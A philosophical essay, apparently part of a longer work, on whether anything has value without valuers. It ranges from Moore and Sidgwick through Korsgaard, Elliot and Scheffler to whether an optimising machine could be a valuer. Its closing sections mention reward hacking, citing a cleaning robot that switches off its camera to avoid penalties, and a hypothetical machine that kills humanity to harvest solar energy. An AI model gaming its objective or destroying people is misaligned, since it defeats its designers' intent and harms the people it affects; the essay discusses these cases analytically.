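The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted the bearer claim in a broad form. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that apart from the qualities of human beings, people can find nothing good that is unrelated to human existence, or at least to some consciousness. He thought that people who call the beauty of scenery objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He wrote that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could contemplate. He allowed that an artist may care about making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, and that someone may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. Still, he expected most people to agree on reflection that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the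 excellence of human lives.

Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody would ever see. He asked his readers to imagine a world containing everything they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and stars, in the most exquisite proportions, and then the ugliest world they could, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be sickened by the second. Moore still thought that it was better for the beautiful world to exist, and that someone able to produce either world ought to produce the beautiful one.

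Moore conceded that the choice will almost certainly never arise, that in any real decision some effect on conscious beings would matter more than mere beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But his argument requires only that beauty make some difference to how good an unseen world is. If it does, then something beyond the limits of human existence is good in itself, and Sidgwick's principle fails.

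Moore's case has a gap because it excludes only human beings. A reader may be picturing larks over the mountains, and larks probably enjoy some things. A test of whether value needs valuers requires worlds with no creature that can care about anything, and some readers will feel less sure of their judgment about those worlds.

A more common objection to Moore's thought experiment is that nobody can carry it out. Anyone who imagines the mountains pictures them from somewhere, as a visitor would see them, and what they count as filth depends on their own standards. So their preference for the beautiful world may be a preference about what to look at. This is a good reason to be cautious about the intuition, but it doesn't prove Moore wrong. An astronomer also has to picture the surface of a distant planet from somewhere, but its craters exist whether or not she pictures them.

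Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about which things have value but hardly at all about where value comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore's non-naturalist realism was close to Sidgwick's. On that view, some things really are good, nobody's attitudes make them good, and no natural science could discover that they are good. Sidgwick could therefore hold that only conscious life has value and that this would be true whatever anyone thought.

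Moore later moved toward the view that value requires consciousness. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he already called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. By 1912, in *Ethics*, it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. On this later view, a world without conscious beings has no value in itself, however beautiful it is. But Moore had changed his mind only about which things are good, so the change doesn't support the source claim.

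### The last man

Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, brought a similar question into environmental philosophy with a case that people find easier to respond to. The last human alive, with no hope of a successor, spends his remaining time destroying every animal and plant he can reach. In The Ethics Centre's version, *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, he does this painlessly and efficiently, and kills the microbes too. Most people who hear the story think he does something wrong.

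Routley used the last man case against a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they please so long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. That principle permits what the last man does. Routley concluded that ethics should recognise intrinsic value in things that aren't human, even those that can't feel.

The case is useful because it removes the ordinary human reasons for conservation. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott discusses Bryan Norton's claim that a human-centred ethic can do as much for nature as any other if it takes a broad, long-term view of human interests. Future generations will want the beauty and religious inspiration of forests and wetlands, as well as the services they provide, which people only partly understand. Norton may be right about any decision a government is likely to face,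 but the last man has no future generations to consider.

In *The Last Man*, Lamb examines what the example does and doesn't show. It shows less about value without valuers than it seems to, because many of the victims are valuers themselves. A whale wants things, and even a painless death deprives it of them, so one can condemn the killing of whales and still hold that only conscious creatures matter. In a proper test, the last man would be the last creature with any feelings, and the question would be whether it is wrong for him to cut down redwoods.

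People who still object when he fells the redwoods may be objecting to him. Someone who spends his final days wrecking things for no reason seems spiteful, and one can despise spite without believing that the trees are good in themselves. Comparing two worlds after his death, one with redwoods and one without, would avoid this difficulty, but it would repeat Moore's experiment and raise the same doubts about who is doing the imagining.

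Even if the intuition withstands criticism, it counts only against the bearer claim. People who read about the last man are alive, and they care now about what happens to the trees after everyone has died. The story is consistent both with readers responding to value the trees already have and with readers giving the trees value by caring about them.

Some philosophers try to settle the matter by defining "value" as what human beings value. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, reply that this definition can't be a mere abbreviation, because it is meant to explain a word that people already understand, and ordinary usage doesn't restrict the word to human concerns. They also criticize a popular argument: the preferences of valuers determine what has value, the interests of valuers determine their preferences, and valuers are human, so human interests determine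 what has value. The weak premise is that interests determine preferences. A botanist may want an orchid to survive in a valley where she knows nobody will ever find it, even though its survival does nothing for her.

### Callicott and Rolston

As Benzoni explains it, Callicott can't make sense of value without valuers, so he accepts the source claim, but he denies that human beings are the only things people can value for their own sake. On his account, value is anthropogenic (generated by people) but not anthropocentric (centred on people). Somebody can value a wolf without thinking of its usefulness or the pleasure of watching it. In Callicott's terms, the wolf is then valuable for itself, but not in itself.

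Other philosophers have used the same distinction. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen separate intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has when it is valuable for its own sake. The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation might have final value because of its history, even if an identical pen from the same shop has none. (Langton doubts this and thinks people value the pen for the sake of what Lincoln did with it.) Callicott's wolf would similarly owe its value to something outside it, namely the people who care about it.

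The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston rejects all this. Benzoni, who takes his side, reports that Rolston finds it mistaken and ultimately arrogant to suggest that human beings are the source of value. Teaching notes from Saylor Academy summarize his idea as the claim that things matter for plants, though not to them. An oak takes up water, seals its wounds and resists infection. A drought is bad for it whether or not anyone minds, and droughts were bad for plants long before there were people. The notes therefore count any entity that can defend a value as a valuer. Oaks can't care about anything, so they aren't valuers in the narrower sense used here, and on Rolston's view a forest without animals would have value but no valuers of that kind.

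It is hard to infer that something is good from the fact that it is good for an oak. Penicillin is bad for the bacteria that cause scarlet fever, but few people think the world is in any way worse for that. Callicott can accept every fact about how oaks defend themselves and still maintain that these facts become matters of value only when someone cares about oaks. Even if the charge of arrogance is fair, it doesn't make his theory false.

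Rolston could make a stronger objection. If wolves have value because people value them, their value should vary with public opinion, which has been hostile to wolves for most of recorded history. To say that medieval villagers were wrong about wolves, Callicott needs a theory that allows people to be mistaken in what they value.

### Lewis's dispositional theory

The simplest version of the claim that value comes from valuers is simple subjectivism, which holds that a thing is good if I like it. The theory posits nothing beyond ordinary psychology, and it explains why people tend to pursue what they call good. It also seems about right for strawberry ice cream, one of Langton's examples. But it makes lying good for anyone who likes lying, and such a person could be wrong about that only by misjudging his own tastes.

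Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, keeps value tied to psychology while allowing that we can be wrong about what is valuable. He holds that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He notes that this definition leaves several things to specify, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

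He answers that valuing is desiring to desire. If a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, she desires it without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when one has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, which means having imagined, vividly and thoroughly, what it would be like if it came about. Someone who longs to be famous might stop wanting to want fame after properly imagining the photographers outside the house. "We" are the speaker and others with the same dispositions. This allows for relativism, because two groups of people might still value different things after imagining everything as fully as they could.

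Lewis's theory suits Moore's experiment surprisingly well. When Moore's readers dwell on the mountains and the filth, they are doing what Lewis requires for finding out what is valuable. If they would all come to value the existence of the beautiful world, then its existence is a value, even though the theory locates the source of that value in their psychology. But there may be nothing that a world without minds would be like, and so nothing for readers to imagine.

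The most common worry about the theory is that it makes value depend on an accident. If human beings had evolved to relish the suffering of strangers, and still relished it after careful thought, would the suffering have been good? Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort". One can read "we" as people as they actually are, and so judge the cruel population by actual human dispositions. Philosophers call this rigidified valuing. But the cruel population could judge us in the same way, and the theory gives us no reason to prefer our verdict except that it is ours.

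### Street's constructivism

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) starts from the accident that troubles Lewis's readers. She defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She asks realists to explain how those truths relate to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our attitudes.

Natural selection put strong pressure on what creatures treated as reasons to act. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to do something would have run off cliffs, and one that treated kinship as a reason to attack would have killed its young. People nearly everywhere think they have special obligations to their own children and should return favours, as an evolutionary biologist would expect. Chimpanzees, too, seem to experience another's help as calling for help in return. Selection acted on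 these more basic inclinations, which people share with other animals, rather than on considered judgements, which came late and probably aren't heritable.

A realist could say that these pressures had nothing to do with evaluative truth. But then it would be an astonishing coincidence if evolution had pushed people towards true judgements, and most of what they believe about value is probably wrong. Or a realist could say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive evaluative truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants because the care helped the children. Adding that the care was also good independently of what anyone thought doesn't improve the explanation.

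She concludes that evaluative truth depends on evaluative attitudes. In the constructivist version she uses as an illustration, people have a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, they would judge that they have that reason. Reflective equilibrium is the state they would reach by testing their judgements against one another and revising those that don't stand up. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken, by a standard that his own attitudes set, if his other values would lead him to give up that judgement.

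She writes, "Before life began, nothing was valuable." On her account, creatures began to value things because those that did so tended to survive, and only then did things become valuable. Her claim about the time before life is stronger than the theory requires. If value is a function of attitudes, people could apply the attitudes they have today to the Earth of four billion years ago, and some would find its volcanic coasts magnificent. Her claim follows only if the attitudes have to exist at the same time as the thing being valued.

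One realist reply comes from David Enoch, who suggested that survival is at least somewhat good and that evolution selects for what promotes it, so it's no coincidence that evolution pushed people roughly towards the truth. Critics answer that he assumes an evaluative truth in order to show that people can know evaluative truths. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, grants that evolution profoundly affected evaluative judgements, but argues that for the most part nothing follows about what ultimately makes them true.

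Timothy Williamson objected to a different part of Street's argument in 2025. She points out that other communities might have used their evaluative words for other properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is right. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses his response that both communities might be stating mind-independent truths. "Corn" traditionally meant oats in Scotland and means maize in the United States, and neither plant depends on what people call it. Her observation about language is therefore compatible with realism, but this doesn't explain how evolution could have led anyone to those truths.

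### Hedonism and the badness of pain

Many realists fall back on the example of pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks. The example matters especially to hedonists, who need pain and pleasure to have value if anything does. Street poses a separate dilemma for them.

Suppose pain is a sensation that a creature need not mind. Some patients who have had certain drugs or operations for severe pain report that they still feel the sensation but it no longer bothers them. She imagines a further drug that makes a patient with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it's implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. Suppose instead that nothing counts as pain unless the creature feels inclined to avoid it. Then pain may always be bad, but its badness depends at least partly on the creature's own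 aversion, which is an evaluative attitude.

A hedonist can accept that pain always includes aversion and still reject the source claim. Street allows realists to say that Hitler's depravity depended on his attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. His attitudes were part of what made him depraved, but his depravity did not depend on anyone's attitude toward it. The hedonist can likewise say that a state that includes the sufferer's aversion is bad even if nobody, including the sufferer, judges it bad. So the dilemma seems to show that there is no pain in a world where no creature is averse to anything, which hedonists already believed.

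Hedonism implies that an empty world is worthless, whether or not value comes from valuers, because no creature there feels pleasure, the only thing a hedonist counts as good in itself.

### Korsgaard's regress

Callicott, in *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics*, traces the objectivist idea of intrinsic value to Immanuel Kant. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard finds something closer to the source claim in Kant. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, she contrasts her "rationalist" account with subjectivism, which in her usage identifies good ends by reference to some psychological state, and with Moore's objectivism, which treats goodness as a property that things simply have. She classes hedonism as subjectivist, which obscures the agreement between Moore and a hedonist like Sidgwick about where value comes from.

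Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that "instrumental" and "intrinsic", which people often treat as opposites, belong to different distinctions. One distinction is between valuing a thing as a means and valuing it as an end. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. On this view, people can rightly pursue an end for its own sake even if its value comes from people's interest in it.

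Her argument then works backwards from an ordinary choice. Suppose that a woman decides to learn the cello.

1. If she regards her choice as rational, she must regard playing the cello as good.
2. Playing the cello isn't good independently of anyone's interest in it.
3. So its goodness depends on some further condition, such as her wanting to play or the happiness it will bring her.
4. Desires and happiness are themselves good only on conditions. A torturer's happiness in his work isn't good just because he wants it.
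5. The search for conditions can end only with something whose goodness has no condition.
6. What remains at the end is the power of rational choice. Playing the cello is good because a rational being has chosen it.
7. So she must regard her own rational nature as unconditionally valuable, and for the same reason she must regard everyone else's in that way.

Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes a passage in which Korsgaard describes rational nature as the "unconditioned condition" of the goodness of anything. The argument is attractive because it seems to derive the worth of persons from something that nobody who makes choices can avoid. But it might not bind a machine that merely optimises.

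Much of the argument depends on the second step. *The Value of Humanity* observes that the argument relies heavily on Korsgaard's separate arguments against realism, and a realist will say that the woman chose the cello because playing it was already worthwhile. Langton finds gaps nearly everywhere else. Someone could regard an action as rational without regarding its end as good, or regard the end as good without thinking that they had made it good. They could credit themselves with the power to make things good but deny it to other people, or credit others with that power and still not think that those people had any value themselves. Finally, even if everyone had to treat people as valuable, it wouldn't follow that people were valuable.

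Langton's best-known objection is to the inference from conferring value to having it. The source of something good needn't be good. War can produce good poets, and chicken manure good roses. She admits that this may be too quick, and mentions a defence by Allen Wood, who compares choice with authority and argues that someone who treats a person's recommendations as authoritative must already respect the person. But she doubts that Korsgaard can use this defence, because Wood has a realist view of what conferring value involves.

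Korsgaard later came to think that human beings confer value on themselves, as they do on everything else. Langton tests this with the letters of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in 1791 after a love affair had ended. Kant replied, but he did not answer her second letter, in 1793, in which she told him that nothing attracted her, that she felt a vast emptiness inside and around her, and that she seemed to herself almost superfluous. She took her own life ten years later. If people have value only because they value themselves, von Herbert had none, and what she believed about herself was true. Korsgaard comes close to accepting this when she writes that it is hard to say that someone who dies in such a state of mind has done wrong, since he has violated no value he still believes in.

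Langton takes it as a reason to reject the theory. In her view, von Herbert had the same worth as anyone else throughout, and the emptiness was only in her valuing. She thinks Kant would have agreed, because he said that even God is morality's lawgiver but not its author. *Value without regress* (Timmermann, 2006) also denies that Kant gave the regress argument, and reads the relevant passage of the *Groundwork* as a survey of candidates for an objective end. None of this refutes Korsgaard's argument, which could be sound even if Kant never made it. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) offers a modified version to avoid the objections of Langton and others. But von Herbert's case is a real problem for any view that makes a person's worth depend on her own attitudes.

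The original regress also implies that a world with animals but no people contains nothing good, even for the animals, because it makes the goodness of everything depend on rational choice. Korsgaard has since tried to extend the argument to include the animal side of human nature. On this version, things are good because they are good for creatures, including other animals. Kahn argues in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* that the extension fails, because people might value their own animality only as the animality of rational beings.

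### Which positions make an empty world worthless

Evaluative dependence requires that a thing could outlast all valuers and would then be worth nothing. Hedonism, Sidgwick's broader view and the view Moore held in 1912 all support it without relying on the source claim. Korsgaard's regress supports it through the source claim, since without choosers nothing meets the condition for being good. Langton's alternative is less decisive because, although the unconditional worth of persons would disappear with them, she leaves open whether anything else could be good without them.

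Simple subjectivism supports evaluative dependence if it holds that a thing has value only while someone likes it. Street's remark about the time before life also suggests evaluative dependence. Apart from that remark, her theory leaves the question open, as do Lewis's and Callicott's, because all three make value depend on attitudes, and people have attitudes about worlds they will never see. These theories allow value in a world without valuers if the attitudes of living people can give value to a forest that outlasts them, but not if the attitudes have to exist in that world.

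If either Moore's 1903 view or Rolston's is right, some things can have value without valuers. But both views give much less support to the value of stored energy than to that of a sunset or an oak. Energy can have instrumental value that nobody notices, as penicillin did, in Langton's example, for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do. Sunlight that kept an unvisited forest alive would have this kind of value on Rolston's view, and on Moore's if the forest was beautiful. But the machine uses its energy to run more collectors, which shade the oaks. For that energy to have value, it would have to be good in itself, as Langton's miser thinks money is, and none of these philosophers thinks that about energy.

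## Which valuers count, and whether they must still exist

Even if all value comes from valuers, a world without valuers isn't necessarily worthless. People can admire an empty house from the street, and they might likewise value a forest in a world where nobody lives. The absence of valuers makes a world worthless only if valuers have to exist in the world they are judging.

There are two ways to judge the value of forests in a world where no creature that could care about anything ever evolved. One is to use the attitudes of valuers in that world. There are none, so by this method the forests have no value. The other is to use the attitudes that people have now, in the actual world, and many people would be glad for such forests to exist. Economists face a similar choice when they put a value on the English harvest of 1300. They can value the wheat harvested that year at the prices people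 paid then or at today's prices.

### Valuing a world without being in it

O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, thinks that people who infer "no valuers, no value" confuse the source of value with its object. His example is an emotivist, who thinks that moral statements express attitudes and state no facts. She can cheer for a world where her great-grandchildren live without poverty after her death, for rainforests that outlast the human species, or for a possible world in which humans never existed. Nothing in emotivism limits her attitudes to things that exist while she has them, so she can condemn Routley's last man.

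Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, develops a similar idea into a theory of what value judgements mean. On his account, to call something valuable is to say that the person judging approves of it, given their attitudes at that time and in that world. The meaning of "now" shifts in a similar way. If Jill said yesterday, "It is raining now," and Jack says today, "It isn't raining now," they don't contradict each other. Nor do they if Jill says that wild nature has value for its own sake and Jack denies it, though they may well oppose each other over whether to build a dam.

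Elliot tests the theory on trilobites, sea creatures that died out about 250 million years ago. Under the theory, they had value for their own sake if he approves of their having existed. He never met one, but he only needs to be able to think about them. He says they already had value when they were alive, because they had the features he now approves of.

He treats the far future the same way. If he would approve of the living things that remain after the last conscious creature has died, they will have value, even though he will have died by then. The same applies to a world where evolution never produced consciousness. He can even say that nature would still have had value if he had grown up not caring about it, because he judges that case by the attitudes he has now.

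This is rigidified valuing. Let $a_w$ be the attitudes that valuers have in world $w$, and let $@$ be the actual world. Without rigidification, the judges change with the world:

$$x\text{ has value in }w\iff a_w\text{ favour }x\text{ as it is in }w$$

With rigidification, the judges stay the same whichever world they are judging:

$$x\text{ has value in }w\iff a_@\text{ favour }x\text{ as it is in }w$$

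If $w$ has no valuers, nothing in $w$ can meet the first condition, but things in $w$ may still meet the second. Elliot's version replaces $a_@$ with the attitudes of one judge at one time. "Favour" means that the judge would approve of the thing if they considered it, so something can have value before anyone has thought about it.

Money seems to follow the first formula. If nobody in a world wants dollars, their acceptance in another world wouldn't make them money there. So even if rigidified valuing is right about value, an objective such as purchasing power can still depend on living people.

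Elliot accepts that, on his theory, an empty world has value only because he exists to judge it. He denies that it would have lacked value if he had never existed. Dates work in much the same way, which helps show how these claims could both be true. The Battle of Marathon took place in 490 BC only according to a calendar devised a thousand years later. But we can describe a world where nobody ever devised that calendar and still say that the battle took place there in 490 BC.

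Robin Attfield and Andrew Belsey objected that Elliot had shown how actual valuations could apply to worlds without valuers, but not how there could be value if no valuers had ever existed. Elliot replied that, for a subjectivist, value without valuers is just the value that actual people find in worlds without valuers. That answers the objection as they worded it, but they may have wanted value that doesn't depend on any judge, which his theory can't provide. *Reply to William Godfrey-Smith* compares value's possible dependence on valuers to the dependence of lies on liars. A lie in a forged letter can outlast the forger, but a world where nobody ever tried to deceive anyone contains no lies. If value is like that, a forest could keep its value after humanity died out, but a forest in a world that never had valuers would have none.

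### Whether value becomes hostage to what people care about

A population that relished cruelty could use Lewis's theory against us. Similarly, human beings who had evolved in deserts and found forests repulsive could use it to judge our forests worthless, just as we can use it to value their forests. Rigidification lets us say that forests would have been valuable whatever people thought of them, but it gives forests no value beyond what our attitudes already gave them.

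The same problem arises over time. If everyone has lost interest in forests by 2100, people could then say that today's forests were never valuable. They would be right by their standards, just as Elliot is right by his when he says that trilobites had value.

Elliot doesn't count every passing like or dislike. The attitudes that matter arguably have to be compatible with justified beliefs and free of bad inferences. They must also survive critical reflection, and the person must prefer to have them. These conditions would exclude a man's hatred of trees if he thinks they spread plague, but not the desert people's attitudes if those people had thought the matter through.

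He also argues that objectivists gain nothing in practice. If Jack and Jill agree on every fact about a rainforest but not on its value, each can say that the other has failed to perceive the truth, and then neither has anything more to say. This seems right about how arguments go, but someone worried about the desert people wants to know whether those people are mistaken, not how to persuade them.

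Routley and Routley tried to make value less dependent on actual people. They accept that no value is completely detached from valuers, but hold that these valuers are ideal and "need in no way exist". Logicians use possible situations in a similar way, to work out what would have been true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. On their view, a thing could be valuable even if the combined preferences of everyone who ever lives were against it, so the desert people could be wrong about forests.

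Mathews (2010), in *Environmental Philosophy*, describes a simpler version. On this version, if people value natural things for their own sake, those things keep their value after human extinction because it will still be true that people would value them if there were any people. She reports that critics found the argument strained.

Deciding which possible valuers count is difficult, because some love forests and others would rather have car parks. Routley and Routley speak of "appropriate" valuers. If these are the valuers who recognise what a forest is worth, the forest must already have that worth before they value it. If they are the ones who resemble us, the theory is rigidified valuing again.

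O'Neill considers a related view that value is like colour. Grass would still be green if everyone were blind, because it would still look green to someone with good eyesight in good light. Likewise, a forest could be good because an ideal observer would approve of it, even if no observer ever came. O'Neill thinks this view differs from ordinary subjectivism mainly in what people choose to call a real property.

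He finds a stronger kind of objectivity in biology. Like Rolston, he holds that some things are good for living creatures whatever anyone thinks, as mild winters are for greenfly. But he denies that anyone therefore ought to want those creatures to flourish, so a gardener can recognise what is good for greenfly and still spray them without inconsistency.

Objectivists also disagree about the empty forest. On Moore's 1903 view, the forest has value if it is beautiful, but W. D. Ross, whom O'Neill quotes, thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. The table shows how each standard applies to a beautiful forest in a world without valuers.

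| Standard | Is the forest valuable? | Could a change in attitudes alter the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes that people have now | Yes, if they would approve of it on reflection | Yes, a change in what people here care about |
| Attitudes in the forest's own world | No, because nobody there has any | Yes, if a creature that cared about the forest appeared there |
| Mind-independent standards | Yes on Moore's 1903 view, no on Ross's | No |

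If the forest is replaced with a shell of solar collectors, the answer in the first row probably changes, because most people want energy only for what someone can do with it. The argument from valuers is then right that the machine's hoard has no value, but the reason is that no one is left to use the energy, not that value disappears along with valuers.

If valuing is rigidified, so that present attitudes set the standard, planners can measure the value of a forest that will outlast people by asking people how much they care about it. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, considers critics who object that planners can't weigh a value that is independent of everyone's valuations. He replies more generally that healthcare decisions already weigh, however roughly, the value that people have for their own sake. He argues that this value can't be infinite,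 because then saving a hundred lives would be no better than saving one.

### People who expect no successors

Present attitudes can apply to a future without people, but they might change if people learned that such a future was close. Samuel Scheffler examined this possibility in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). His "afterlife" is the continued existence of other people after one's own death.

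In Scheffler's doomsday case, you will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that many things you care about would then seem less worth doing. Research into a cure for cancer is an obvious example if the cure is decades away, but he thinks the same would be true of writing novels, studying history and perhaps even some ordinary pleasures.

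Part of your distress in the doomsday case would be about the people you love, who would die with the planet. Scheffler removes this factor in a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Human beings have become infertile and nobody has been born for over twenty-five years, but nobody will die early because of it. Scheffler expects people to lose heart much as they would in the doomsday case. Yet people already know that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and this rarely stops them from composing music or founding libraries. They seem to rely on strangers being born later. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of those strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

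His main claim is that people would lose confidence in the worth of what they do. This is a claim about attitudes, and it would take further argument to show that their activities really would be worth less, or that they would be justified in thinking so. Someone with depression may stop seeing any point in playing the piano even though it is as worthwhile as before.

In comments in the same book, Harry Frankfurt replies that friendship and music could matter as much as before, since people don't enjoy them for the sake of later generations. Susan Wolf points out that humanity will die out eventually anyway. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because this seems a bad reason. If his despair is unreasonable, perhaps ours would be too, even if the end were much closer.

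Scheffler's prediction matters for Elliot's theory, which ties value to a time. People who expect successors may care about the forests of the distant future, while the last generation may be too dispirited to care about them. The same forest would then have value relative to the first group's attitudes but not the second's.

But Scheffler's cases give little support to the argument from valuers, because they concern living people who know that extinction is coming. After the extinction, nobody will be left to feel discouraged. Even if human activities get much of their point from later generations, it doesn't follow that everything else does, or that a machine counting joules would pursue its objective any less because no humans will come after it.

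James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), doubts that the timing of extinction matters from an impersonal, timeless point of view. Humanity will end at some time, and if it doesn't matter how many people ever live, it is hard to see why a later end would be better. He thinks people do have reasons to care about the timing, but only from the standpoint of their own generation. They have children and plans, and an early end would be a disaster for both. Elliot's judgements depend similarly on the standpoint of the person judging.

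In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues instead that humanity has value for its own sake because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science. He thinks this gives people a reason to sustain humanity but no reason to create as many happy people as possible. Similarly, people who love the Welsh language may want it to survive without wanting the largest possible number of Welsh speakers.

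On Frick's view, human extinction is a terrible loss even if forests, paintings and stores of energy keep all their value. That loss would matter to an optimiser only if its objective included humanity as well as energy. The argument from valuers starts from the objective the optimiser already has, so Frick's view can't support it.

### Whether the machine is itself a valuer

The machine that encloses the Sun may itself be able to care about things. If so, somebody still values the energy after the machine kills everyone else. As with a stockpile of resources, the machine can then satisfy the first premise just by surviving.

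The rest of us don't have to accept a machine's values. Elliot allows that there may be many valuers besides himself, perhaps some of them nonhuman, but leaves open whether their valuing matters from his point of view. He could agree that the machine treasures its joules and still think them worthless. The machine could likewise understand what people treasure and see no value in it.

Whether the machine qualifies as a valuer depends on how much valuing requires. On a looser definition that Elliot mentions, a valuer needs only preferences, and those preferences may not have to be conscious. He sees some resemblance between a person's preference and a simple organism's tendency to secure nutrients. An advanced optimiser would resemble a person in more ways than that organism does, because it would rank outcomes, give up one thing to get more of another, and work around obstacles.

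Human preferences also seem to matter when nobody is feeling them. A patient under anaesthetic still prefers not to lose a leg, and a surgeon who amputates it needlessly has wronged her even before she wakes. If satisfying preferences matters in itself, whether or not anyone feels the satisfaction, it is hard to see why a preference must ever be felt in order to count.

The surgeon's patient, however, will wake up and mind, whereas a thermostat never minds failing to keep a room at 20 degrees. Anyone who counts every system with a target as a valuer has to include thermostats and guided missiles, and perhaps bureaucracies, which O'Neill thinks can flourish at the expense of the people in them. He notes that we can know what is good for a virus or a dictatorship and have no reason to promote it. An opponent of this broad definition can say the same about an unconscious optimiser.

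Elliot's own stricter conditions fall between these positions. They require a valuer to be able to reflect critically on its attitudes and prefer to keep them, which a thermostat can't do but a very capable machine might. The conditions don't explicitly mention consciousness, but they implicitly require it if "preferring" and "reflecting" imply some kind of experience.

### Kiefer's case against digital valuers

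In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that digitally simulated agents can't truly value anything, however intelligent they become. The argument concerns motivation and value, not consciousness, though Kiefer thinks the requirements for consciousness may be similar. Like the e/acc writers, Kiefer connects life with entropy, but reaches a conclusion much less favorable to machines.

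In Kiefer's view, motivation in living things consists of maximising entropy within constraints. One of several formulas that express this idea is "empowerment", the amount of control that an agent's actions give it over what happens next:

$$I(S;A)=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S$ is the resulting state, and $H$ is information-theoretic entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a walker at a crossroads is equally likely to take any of four roads, each leading to a different town. The uncertainty about where she will end up is 2 bits, and it falls to zero once she has picked a road, so her empowerment is 2 bits. At a dead end, only one outcome is possible, so her empowerment is zero. A swimmer caught in a whirlpool that may throw her onto any of four beaches, whatever she does, also has zero empowerment, because her actions don't reduce the uncertainty about where she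 will land.

A programmer could give a digital agent this formula as its objective, but Kiefer thinks the agent would still lack motivation. In a living thing, the same physical process uses up energy and generates action, and small fluctuations build up into coherent behaviour. A digital computer works by suppressing fluctuations, because its transistors must register a definite 0 or 1, and large random variation in them would make the simulated agent break down. On this view, electricity drives the hardware, but the simulated agent has no desire that drives what it does.

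Kiefer argues that knowledge is easier to put into a machine than desires are, because any lasting trace can carry information for something able to decode it, while a desire has to produce action from within. Kiefer supports the contrast with "reward hacking", in which a system raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess may switch off its camera.

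This is weak evidence that the robot lacks values, because people also exploit badly chosen targets without ceasing to be valuers. A school may coach children for an exam and neglect the subject, for example. The physical part of the argument is more interesting, but it needs a reason why caring should depend on fluctuations. If surgeons gradually replaced a woman's neurons with digital parts that did the same jobs more reliably, and she went on raising her children and grieving for her father, it would be strange to conclude that she had stopped caring about them just because her new neurons were less noisy. Kiefer could insist that she had, but that would need more support than the contrast between fires and computers.

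If Kiefer is right, the first premise again makes humanity important, because a digital machine couldn't replace people as valuers, though one on different hardware might. But a digital machine could still take the Solar System apart, because an optimiser only needs to select effective actions, whether or not anything in it counts as caring.

### A future with nobody conscious in it

Many people would be less troubled by the end of humanity if the machines that replaced us were happy. Bostrom uses the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for the opposite possibility, a society full of technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them.

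Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, guess that a superintelligence wouldn't need consciousness. They note that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have gained nothing from replacing its estimates of who was winning with pleasure and pain. They also argue that a feature of minds is most likely to last into the distant future if something wants it there. A machine that began without consciousness would probably have no reason to acquire it, and one that began with it might remove it if consciousness didn't serve the machine's goals. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well under 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, but they stress that these are guesses.

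Consciousness may be a common result of building complex minds. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, but their last common ancestor was a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may have arisen separately in each line. On several leading theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on living tissue, so a digital system could be conscious.

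Even a conscious machine might feel very little. David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious but have no pleasure, pain or emotion, and he thinks it would be wrong to kill one for a trivial convenience. If he is right, a future of Vulcans would contain minds that matter, although a hedonist would find nothing of value in it. If unconscious preferences count as well, a galaxy of unconscious machines could contain a great deal of value, provided their preferences were satisfied. Most people alive today would probably still see no value in that galaxy.

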